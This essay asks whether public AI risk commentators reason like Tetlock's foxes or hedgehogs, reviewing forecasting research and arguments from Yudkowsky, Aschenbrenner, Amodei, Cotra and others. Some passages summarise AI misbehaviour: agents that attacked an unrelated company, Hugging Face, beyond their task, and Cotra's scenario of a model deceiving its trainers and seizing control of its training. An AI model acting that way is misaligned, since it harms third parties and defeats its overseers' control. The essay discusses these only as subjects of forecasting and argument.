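# Whether AI Risk Commentators Can Be Sorted into Foxes and Hedgehogs

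## What foxes and hedgehogs are, and what the original research found

Hedgehogs are thinkers who explain and predict most things from one central theory, while foxes draw on many partial theories and weigh them against each other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the terms famous among forecasters with his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reported that the foxes among political experts predicted world events better than the hedgehogs did.

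People who comment publicly on the risks and progress of artificial intelligence (AI) seem sortable in the same way. Some argue from one account of how intelligent machines must behave, while others combine many partial considerations and arrive at a middling probability. Nobody can yet check their largest predictions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, so people may judge commentators by their style of thinking instead of their track record. How well this can work depends first on how strong Tetlock's finding was and whether it held up when he and his colleagues tested it again.

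### Berlin's game and Tetlock's measurements

The names go back to a fragment by the ancient Greek poet Archilochus, in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used it in his 1953 essay *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, which is mainly about Tolstoy's view of history. Berlin counted Plato, Dante and Dostoyevsky among the hedgehogs, and Aristotle, Shakespeare and Joyce among the foxes. Berlin thought Tolstoy fit neither group, because Tolstoy had the talents of a fox but believed that one ought to be a hedgehog. Berlin later said that he had meant the division as "a kind of enjoyable intellectual game" and that readers had taken it seriously. His essay was about writers and did not address whether foxes or hedgehogs were more accurate.

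Tetlock introduced the question of accuracy. Starting in the late 1980s, he collected predictions from professional experts and compared them with what happened. He gathered 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to an account of a talk he gave at the Long Now Foundation (2007). Some questions looked as far as five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would remove Gorbachev. Jason Collins describes the format in *Expert Political judgment*. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each one was, for instance that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

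Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts between the two poles. *Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reprinted some of its items with their point values. Agreeing that politics is more "cloudlike" (inherently unpredictable) than "clocklike" moves a person four points towards the fox. Agreeing that scholars are close to a simple explanation of politics moves a person five points towards the hedgehog, as does agreeing that people more often drop good ideas too soon than cling to bad ones too long. Another item described both animals and asked the experts to place themselves. The result is a continuous score, and most people fall somewhere between the poles.

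### Scoring a forecast

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In a later tournament, for example, one question released in November 2011 was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. He was, so a forecaster who had given him a 75% chance of staying scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Many papers also add the squared gap for the other answer, (0 − 0.25)², which doubles the score to 0.125 and produces a scale from 0 to 2.

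The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Here that is ln 0.75, about −0.29, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The two rules differ most in how they score confident mistakes. Someone who had given Assad a 1% chance of staying would have a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1, and a logarithmic score of −4.6. At 0%, the Brier score would be 1 and the logarithmic score would be minus infinity.

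Researchers also split accuracy into calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. For example, someone who gives every election the historical average chance of a change of government is well calibrated but shows no discrimination.

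### What Tetlock found in 2005

Most of the traits Tetlock looked at made no difference. Conservatives did no better or worse than liberals, and optimists no better or worse than pessimists. Thinking style did make a difference. Tetlock told the journalist Sharon Begley, in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, that the fox–hedgehog dimension "did what none of the other traits did", in economics as well as in politics. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Collins adds that a crude rule that the recent past will continue beat the experts, and that proper statistical models beat them by much more, which popular retellings tend to omit.

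*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of research on what distinguishes good forecasters, reports a correlation of .35 between fox-like thinking and calibration in the 2005 data. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, about 12%. That is large for a personality measure, but most of the differences in calibration between experts were unrelated to thinking style, and many individual hedgehogs must have been better calibrated than many individual foxes.

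In the same data, experts whose written reasoning was more balanced, with more "however" and "on the other hand", were less overconfident (a correlation of about .37). Experts whom governments and the media often called on were more overconfident (.33). Anyone who lists well-known AI commentators is therefore choosing people partly for their prominence, which was correlated with overconfidence among political experts.

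Tetlock has credited hedgehogs with the occasional bold call that comes true, and in an NPR item on the site of the radio station WFDD he calls them the "big idea people, more decisive". An invented example shows how a forecaster can make such a call and still have a bad average score. Suppose ten dramatic events are each unlikely, and one of them happens. A hedgehog whose theory implies all ten gives each a 90% chance, while a fox gives each 10%. The hedgehog scores 0.01 on the event that happened and 0.81 on each of the other nine, for an average of 0.73, which is worse than the fox's 0.09. But only the hedgehog predicted the event, and anyone who had acted on the fox's forecast would have been unprepared for it.

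Which of the two is more useful depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the Brier score treats both errors alike. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that real analysts sound the alarm more readily when a miss would do great harm. People who warn of an AI catastrophe can fairly use the same argument to justify acting on an improbable warning, but it gives no reason to think the warning more probable.

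### The scale in later tournaments

The best later test came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers, and outscored the other university teams two years in a row. The volunteers took psychological tests before forecasting began. Mellers and colleagues compared the test results of 743 people with their accuracy on 199 questions about world politics and economics.

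Hedgehogs did slightly worse than foxes. The correlation between being a hedgehog and forecasting error was .09, which explains less than 1% of the variation, and Mellers and colleagues did not count it as statistically significant. The table also lists the correlations for the other things they measured. A minus sign means that higher values tended to go with smaller errors.

| Trait, condition or behaviour | Correlation with error |
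|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −.49 |
| Working in a team | −.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −.30 |
| Pattern-recognition test (Raven's matrices) | −.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −.18 and −.20 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −.17 |
| Cognitive reflection test | −.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.10 |
| Hedgehog rather than fox | .09 |
| Need for closure | .03 |

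The size of these correlations is a better guide than whether they were statistically significant. Actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, had a significant correlation of .10. The fox–hedgehog scale's correlation differed by only .01, which is too little to show that one trait predicts accuracy and the other does not. With 743 people, any correlation above roughly .07 would normally be significant at the usual 5% level, so it is a little puzzling that the fox–hedgehog result was not. Both correlations are small compared with those Atanasov and Himmelstein collected from 16 papers. They found dozens, and the median for measures other than past accuracy was .20.

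The correlation of .09 most likely comes from a scale of several items, so its weakness is probably not due to a one-question measure too crude to catch the trait. Mellers and colleagues describe a single question, with answers from 1 (very fox-like) to 5 (very hedgehog-like), and report an average of 3.82, which they read as slightly hedgehog-like. But the scores in their table run from 1.9 to 6, which is impossible on a five-point question. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback sheet for participants, describes a scale of several items running from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.81. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention both the single question and a ten-item scale. If Mellers and colleagues used the longer scale, their average of 3.82 is slightly to the fox side of the midpoint.

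The drop from .35 to .09 has better explanations. The volunteers' fox–hedgehog scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point on the seven-point scale, which is too little variation to explain much. Extreme hedgehogs may not sign up for a contest that publishes their errors. The .35 also refers to calibration alone, while the .09 refers to the whole Brier score. Tournament questions stayed open for 109 days on average, so a grand theory of history was less likely to mislead forecasters than it would be over five years. The style may matter mostly among committed experts making long-range predictions, in which case the older figure is more relevant to AI commentators. The tournament data neither support that pattern nor rule it out.

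Both studies also relied on people's descriptions of themselves, which can be wrong, as in Tolstoy's case. Measures of what forecasters did or wrote have predicted accuracy better. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in two sets of written forecasts analysed by Karvetski and colleagues (2021), people who weighed opposing considerations against each other had smaller errors (correlations of .20 and .28), as did people who mentioned comparable past cases (.18 and .32). Some of this may reflect effort, because forecasts with longer explanations also tended to be more accurate (.12 and .22). Still, the results suggest that it is better to sort commentators by their arguments than by whether they call themselves foxes or hedgehogs.

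Citing comparable cases is called taking an outside view, which means starting a forecast from how similar cases turned out. For Assad, that meant looking at how often rulers facing an uprising lose office within three months. An inside view is built from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as the loyalty of the army, the size of the protests and the pressure from abroad. The project's training taught people to take the outside view, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Mellers and colleagues assigned the training at random and found that it improved accuracy, which is better evidence of cause than any personality score. The course covered too much for anyone to say which part improved accuracy. Some of its advice amounts to instruction in behaving like a fox, and the course helped more than thinking of oneself as a fox did.

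The strongest correlation in the table, between frequent updating and accuracy, also calls for caution, because people who revisited a question often could take in late news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the advantage of frequent updating disappeared, while the other relationships stayed strong.

Tetlock's later work has moved away from using the scale to find talented forecasters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which has Tetlock among its six authors, presents a battery of quick tests for this purpose. The battery includes number series, matrices and graph reading, but no fox–hedgehog questionnaire. This shows that the researchers now expect such tests to provide a usable signal. Leaving out the questionnaire isn't a judgment on thinking styles, since they set out to use tests of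 reasoning and numeracy.

### From political experts to AI, and from foxes to superforecasters

The political research cannot establish on its own that these findings apply to AI. There is some evidence that accuracy in one subject carries over to others. In Tetlock's 2005 data, experts who were well calibrated inside their specialty tended to be well calibrated outside it (a correlation of .39), and in the tournament the same people tended to do well across regions and types of question. But all of those questions concerned politics and economics, where there are many past elections, coups and recessions to compare. Mellers and colleagues also say that forecasting skill requires a reasonably stable environment and the chance to practise. Their volunteers had constant feedback on a long run of questions, whereas someone estimating the chance of extinction from AI this century has neither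 a stable environment nor a chance to practise. Foxes may do better on AI as well, but that has to be shown with AI questions, and forecasters have now answered enough of those to check directly.

Superforecasters are people selected for high measured accuracy in past tournaments, so treating them as foxes is another shortcut. The Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of each season's performers together in elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that it identified them by performance rank alone, with no test of thinking style. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that the group's accuracy held up for two years across hundreds of questions, when luck alone would have faded. They credit cognitive ability and style, skill at the task, motivation and the stimulating teams,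 and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

Choosing people for their accuracy favors foxes only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of .09 between accuracy and fox-like thinking, their average fox score should be about 0.2 standard deviations above everyone else's, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The group would have nearly the usual mix of foxes and hedgehogs. So a disagreement about AI between superforecasters and AI specialists is between people with a record of accuracy on other subjects and people who know AI. Researchers would have to measure each group's thinking style separately.

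## What the commentators' own arguments show about their reasoning

In the political research, people's written arguments predicted their accuracy better than their answers about their own thinking style did. The best-known writers on AI have published long arguments, which a reader can check for signs of a fox or a hedgehog. Four tests cover most of what people mean when they say someone reasons from one big idea.

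One test is how many independent models a writer relies on. A reader can estimate this by supposing that a premise is false and checking how much of the conclusion would still hold. Five analogies for the same mechanism count as one model, because they all fail if the mechanism is wrong. A second test is how probable the writer thinks the conclusion is. Many forecasts about AI are conditional ("if the trend continues"), so the reader has to separate the writer's confidence in the condition from their confidence in what follows from it. A third test is whether the writer names an observation that would change the conclusion, preferably one that could come soon. A fourth is how many subjects the writer explains with the main idea.

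Tetlock defines hedgehogs mostly by how many models they use and how much each model is meant to explain. Hedgehogs are often confident and closed-minded too, but they don't have to be. A forecaster with a single theory can give it a 60% chance of being right and say in advance what would refute it, while someone who averages six methods may be far too sure of the average.

### One argument for extinction

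Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the obvious candidates for hedgehogs. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would kill all of humanity. The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody knows what goals a finished system has.
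2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it something like drives, and these match the developers' intentions only loosely. Evolution likewise gave people a taste for sweet food instead of a wish to spread their genes.
3. A superintelligence would pursue its goals with resources that people need to stay alive.
4. People would lose the resulting conflict and would get no second attempt.

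*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts with extreme confidence that superintelligence will defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. The book admits ignorance about the details, but a spectator can likewise predict that a chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the claim as "one easy call" about a technology whose course is otherwise hard to imagine.

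Yudkowsky and Soares fit the hedgehog label because they rely on one model. Their book's comparison with evolution, its chess programs and its extinction scenario all illustrate the same mechanism. But they apply the theory more narrowly than the label suggests, to one enormous question, and they make no precise forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Their claim also covers only systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, which leaves room for a different conclusion if that understanding improves.

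Critics have mostly attacked the book on evidence. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their reply "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the main critiques. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader complained that he had hoped for an account of how modern systems work and got a "completely abstract argument". A reviewer for the legal and security site Lawfare named three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

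Calling the theory unfalsifiable seems too strong. Researchers can study whether training gives existing systems the goals that developers intended, even though nobody can wait for extinction to check the prediction. It is harder to say how much such results should count, because defenders can discount good behaviour in current systems if the theory is about far more capable ones. They would do better on the evidence test if they said in advance which findings would lower their estimate, and by how much.

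The tone of a book for the public is also an imperfect guide to how confident its authors are. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI's members sincerely hold their view and also think an unambiguous case works best with the public, while more moderate campaigners sincerely hold a moderate view and also think moderation works better. A rater who measures confidence by tone will therefore partly be measuring each group's ideas about persuasion.

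### Extrapolating from scaling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted rapid AI progress by extrapolating a trend. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* opens with *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

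He starts from GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in that time, and he compares the gain in ability to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. Because computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude per year, he expected another 3 to 6 orders by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and a second jump in ability of the same size. He also expected developers to "unhobble" the models by giving them tools, memory and time to think, which would turn chatbots into something like remote workers.

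The calculation is easy to check, which is a strength. The two growth rates he gives add up to one order of magnitude per year, or four over four years. He calls two orders from larger computers "very likely" and guesses about two from algorithms, which also makes four. His best guess is five orders, ten times the simple extrapolation, and reaching it would roughly require an even larger computer, costing over $100 billion, that he calls only "plausible". The weakest step is translating orders of magnitude into school ages, which he calls difficult and flawed. Even if computing grew as he expected, the size of the resulting jump in ability would still be a matter of judgment.

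Aschenbrenner has one main model and a lot of confidence in it. He writes that "you should never bet against deep learning" and that "We are on course for AGI by 2027". But right after the second claim he warns that "the error bars are large", and earlier he discusses at length how developers could run out of training data, with "a very real chance things stall out". This counts somewhat in his favor on the evidence test, because he names a specific obstacle and says progress would plateau if nobody got around it. On scope he looks much more like a hedgehog. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes how he moves from the trend in computing to rivalry between the United States and China, and to a US government takeover of AGI research. Each of these requires political assumptions that can't be derived from the computing trend.

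Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar argument about progress in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks, and Amodei says they have done so smoothly for a decade. He writes that if this improvement continues, "which is not certain", it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. AI also writes much of Anthropic's code. This speeds up work on the next generation of AI and could lead within one or two years to AI that builds its successor autonomously. In Patel's interview with him, *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Amodei traces his view to a hypothesis about computing power that he has held since 2017, and calls powerful AI nearly certain by 2035.

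The premise doesn't justify "cannot possibly," because researchers can only plot progress on skills they know how to measure, and other skills might improve more slowly without breaking the trend. A commentator in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* makes the related complaint that calling progress jagged up close but smooth overall reinterprets the scaling laws, much as people reinterpreted Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) to keep it alive. Someone who believes in the trend could answer this by stating how long a plateau would have to last to count as a break.

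Amodei reasons differently about whether AI would turn against people. He rejects the idea that training must make AI seek power, calling it a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. But he describes several ways a system could still become dangerous. It might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction, take a moral principle to a murderous extreme, decide that it is inside a video game, or develop something like a paranoid personality. He thinks these possibilities make the risk real, but not that they make disaster inevitable, or even probable from first principles. This reasoning is close to a fox's, yet it appears in the same essay as his confident extrapolation, so a single label for him would hide the difference.

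He has also changed his mind about policy. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although he saw room for a "slight moderation" and a decent chance that stronger measures would become necessary later. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that progress had sped up drastically since the summer as AI took over more of the work of building AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task.

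Amodei does well on the evidence test by naming what changed his mind. But both developments fit what he already believed about fast progress and unpredictable systems, so he could change the policy without changing those beliefs. A concession on scaling would be more telling. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He committed the company to a response if it changed its mind, but did not specify which observations would change it. In the same essay he objects to treating disaster as having a fixed probability, since he thinks the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. This is reasonable, but forecasts that depend on people's choices are harder to score.

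Amodei's arguments have become more ambitious in scope. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he applied the scaling premise to regulation, taxes, biomedical research, civil liberties and geopolitics. His strongest language there, that a model "proves beyond doubt" AI's strategic importance, concerns the hacking abilities of a system that already existed. A rater who only counted emphatic words would mistake it for overconfidence about the future.

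### Arguments for slower progress, or another route

Sceptics can also reason from one idea. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They divide progress into stages: new methods, products, early use, and finally the reorganisation of work around the technology. Each stage has its own pace, and the later ones depend on people and institutions, so a sudden gain in what models can do doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy. In his slides about the paper, under the heading "Big gap between models and products", Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

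From this Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have time to adapt and will keep control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they subtitled a follow-up post "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". The theory of how technologies spread supports most of these confident claims. They apply this one idea to the economy, labour, catastrophic risk and policy, a scope about as wide as Amodei's. They say openly that they aim to state a worldview, which is unusual for a paper, rather than defend a single proposition.

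Other parts of the paper don't fit the hedgehog label. Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) as separate problems. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and to favour resilience, which would be useful even if their own forecast were wrong. A scholar reviewing the paper for the legal site Jotwell adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The theory is also testable. It would be in doubt if AI systems took over the slow later stages themselves, for instance by fitting into workplaces without reorganisation.

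Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is also a sceptic, but he thinks machines will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, are the wrong way to get there. In lectures from 2023 he argued that if each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1% of the time. In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed instead a system that learns a model of the physical world and plans with it.

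The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing can repair them. The argument is therefore much weaker for systems that detect and correct their errors, because they avoid the exponential decline. LeCun also argues, independently of the formula, that text contains too little information about the physical world. He therefore has at least two reasons for one conclusion, which makes him a less pure hedgehog than his blunt statements suggest.

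The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably outside it. He thinks that more data and computing power won't fix this, and that developers need to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. He applies this one diagnosis to nearly every new model. Yet he did very well on the evidence test in December 2024, when he publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten demanding tasks they had listed. Few of the writers who sound more tentative have made predictions that are as easy to check.

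### Several methods, and what they share

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" looks like the work of a fox. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate when training an AI that could transform the economy would become affordable. She weighted six estimates of the computing power required by how plausible she found each one. She gave 5% to the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, 10% to all the computation in the evolution of animal brains, and 10% to an estimate that used the size of the human genome. Three estimates based on scaling up neural networks got 20%, 30% and 15%, and she kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. Combined with projections of computing prices and budgets, these weights gave even odds that the training would be affordable by around 2050.

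The six estimates are less independent than they look, because they all assume that enough computing power is sufficient with methods roughly like the known ones, and Cotra combined all of them with the same projections of prices and spending. If computing power isn't the main obstacle, all six are wrong. When we suppose that the shared assumption is false, as the test requires, the estimates look more like one model with six settings than six models. Cotra did better at responding to evidence, since in 2022 she published a revision that moved her median to 2040 and explained what had changed her mind.

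Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, combined more varied sources in his 2021 series on the "most important century". He used Cotra's report, surveys of AI researchers, estimates from how long ambitious research projects tend to take, and the history of economic growth. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A mistake about computing power would affect only some of these sources. Still, he used the forecast to support a single sweeping thesis, that this century could be the most important in human history, and someone who read only the series title might take him for a hedgehog.

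In a 2022 essay on whether such an AI would take control, Cotra followed one causal story, in which a company trains a system on human feedback, the system learns that deceiving its trainers earns better ratings, and it eventually seizes control of its own training. She stated her assumptions carefully, including that the company takes no specific countermeasures. She weighed several estimates on timing but followed one mechanism on takeover, whereas Amodei follows one trend on timing and weighs several mechanisms on loss of control.

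The next table compares the writers by subject instead of giving each person a single label. The entries are judgments, and another careful reader might change several.

| Writer and subject | Independent models | Confidence | Evidence that would count against it | Scope of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, extinction | One | Very high, given current methods | Better understanding of AI systems | One question |
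| Aschenbrenner (Situational Awareness), AGI by 2027 | One | High, with wide error bars | A plateau from lack of data | Technology, geopolitics, government |
| Amodei, pace of progress | One trend and a feedback loop | High if the trend continues | A break in the trend | Most of public policy |
| Amodei, loss of control | Several | Moderate, with no number | Results from tests of models | One question |
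| Narayanan and Kapoor, slow change | Mostly one | High | Rapid change in how workplaces use AI | Economy, labour, risk, policy |
| LeCun, limits of language models | Two | High | Language models that plan reliably in the physical world | One technology |
| Marcus, limits of neural networks | One | High | Eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Most AI products |
| Cotra, timing | Six estimates with a shared premise | Low | Changes in computing trends and AI abilities | One question |
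| Cotra, takeover | One | Moderate, given no countermeasures | Training methods that prevent deception | One question |

### Whether style and conclusion go together

Eli Lifland is a good test of whether foxes reach moderate conclusions. People tend to expect them to, because averaging several views usually pulls the result towards the middle. The website of *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others in April 2025, lists him as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a long-running forecasting contest. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and one of the two endings is human extinction.

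Lifland and his colleagues used two methods to estimate when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The other estimated when systems would reach the top score on a set of research tasks, and how long it would then take to close the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. Several forecasters supplied their own numbers, and the results were broad distributions rather than single dates. Lifland's own median was later than the date in the story. The two methods were not fully independent, because they shared the important assumption that AI would speed up its own development along the way.

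Lifland, who has a strong record on other questions, used a more fox-like procedure than Aschenbrenner but reached a similar view of the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a much calmer conclusion mostly from one theory. So a commentator's method can't be inferred from how alarming their conclusion is. These few cases can't show how often style and conclusion go together among commentators in general. *AI 2027* has five authors, so it is weak evidence of how Lifland thinks on his own.

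The scenario format can also mislead readers, because a story has to follow one path and so looks like the product of one theory, even if its writers think many other paths are possible. Someone coding Lifland from the story alone would probably call him a hedgehog, but the forecasting appendix alone would probably lead them to call him a fox.

### "Hedgehog" as a name for an opponent

Since Tetlock's book, calling someone a hedgehog has implied that they are probably wrong. The label is convenient to use against an opponent because it lets a critic describe how the person thinks instead of assessing whether their argument is sound. People also know all the qualifications in their own position but often only the main claim of someone else's, so their opponents' thinking looks simpler than it is.

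The commentators already describe each other in similar terms. Amodei warns against "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and says that some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024. He may be right about the social media accounts he has in mind, but a person can estimate the risk as high without having a religious manner, and the reverse is also possible. Amodei had also said that pessimists tacitly assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one goal. In a LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reader replied that this was "a carefully argued conclusion". If so, Amodei treated a conclusion they had defended as an unstated assumption, which made their theory look cruder. Amodei has been labelled too, and complained in September that people accuse him of "doomerism".

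In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that utopian and dystopian visions of AI make the same mistake of treating it as a separate species. That description hardly fits Aschenbrenner's argument from computing trends. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's paper, says the paper is popular mainly because "people would like it to be true", although the writer admits to sharing the wish. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say that writers of speculative books about AGI offer "sweeping visions" of a completely transformed society. These descriptions could all be accurate for some people, but they are a poor basis for classification because each comes from someone with a stake in the dispute and covers a group whose members reason in different ways.

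Claiming the middle ground is no better evidence of being a fox, because a position can be in the middle of a debate without combining the models of the two sides. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes Amodei as seeking a path between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists, and reading notes on Aschenbrenner's series, *Situational Awareness*, describe his "AGI Realism" as a third way between much the same groups. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both base their forecasts of progress mainly on one trend.

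### What blind coding would require

A fairer classification would have several people rate the texts without knowing who wrote them. Readers who know who wrote a text already disagree about it. Lawfare praised the humility of *The Adolescence of Technology* and told legislators to match it, while Quartz called the same essay an "urgent, sweeping" warning. The essay supports both descriptions, so a rating depends heavily on which passages the rater chooses. Two raters could reach opposite verdicts on Aschenbrenner's confidence if one picked "We are on course for AGI by 2027" from the end of his chapter and the other picked "the error bars are large" from the same place.

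The researchers would therefore have to select passages by a fixed rule, such as every paragraph that contains a forecast, and compare only passages from similar kinds of writing, since a popular book and a technical appendix need different amounts of hedging. They would rate each topic separately, because Amodei and Cotra change style between topics. They would also need written definitions with worked examples, especially for deciding whether two models are independent, the hardest of the four judgments.

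Hiding the author is difficult. Many readers would recognise Amodei from the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so an editor would have to replace such phrases and remove names and headline probabilities. The raters could then guess who wrote each passage, which would show how well the masking had worked. Hints of the writer's conclusion will always remain, so the raters should include people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. If the worried raters found more hedgehogs among the sceptics, and the unworried ones found more among the pessimists, the ratings would be measuring disagreement with the author.

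The researchers would then check whether raters agree more often than they would by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of passages, and each assigns 70% of them to the category "one model". They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of passages by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is only moderate agreement.

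Even reliable ratings would not show that either style is more accurate. To test that, the raters would have to finish before anyone compared their ratings with results, and they would have to rate many more writers than the famous ones. In the research on political and other forecasts, a typical correlation between a personal trait and accuracy was about .20. A study needs about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With a dozen commentators, only a correlation above roughly .58 would count as significant, and that is larger than any in the political tournament.

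## Why combining many models should help

People usually expect foxes to forecast better mainly because foxes combine several models, not because of their personality. Every model of a complicated subject is partly wrong, and combining several can cancel out some of their errors. Simple algebra guarantees part of this benefit for any forecasts, including forecasts about AI. The size of the benefit depends on how much the models really differ.

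### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky argued for combining models in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In sequence thinking, a person reasons through one chain of steps in a single model, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the question through several models and weighs their conclusions against each other, limiting how much an uncertain model can count. Karnofsky says this distinction overlaps substantially with the one between foxes and hedgehogs.

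His main example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make it more likely that people eventually settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then cuts the vaccination estimate to a quarter for ordinary doubts. The sequence thinker cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccination charity, and by 95% again because charities like the vaccination charity have a better track record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the space estimate, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's. That is easy to reach when the estimate counts everyone who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker knows the same facts, but treats the space calculation as one shaky point in that charity's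 favour and chooses the vaccines.

Arguments about extinction from AI also combine enormous stakes with uncertain steps, so a limit of this kind affects them more than most.

Karnofsky worries mainly that one bad step can ruin a long chain. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who listed ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics (freezing the body in the hope of later revival) and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. Ten such numbers multiply to between 0.1% and 11%. If the right figure for just one of them were 0.001%, the true product would be at least 50,000 times smaller than Hanson's. A condition he forgot to list could cause an equally large error. Karnofsky expects such mistakes mostly to make unusual plans look better than they are.

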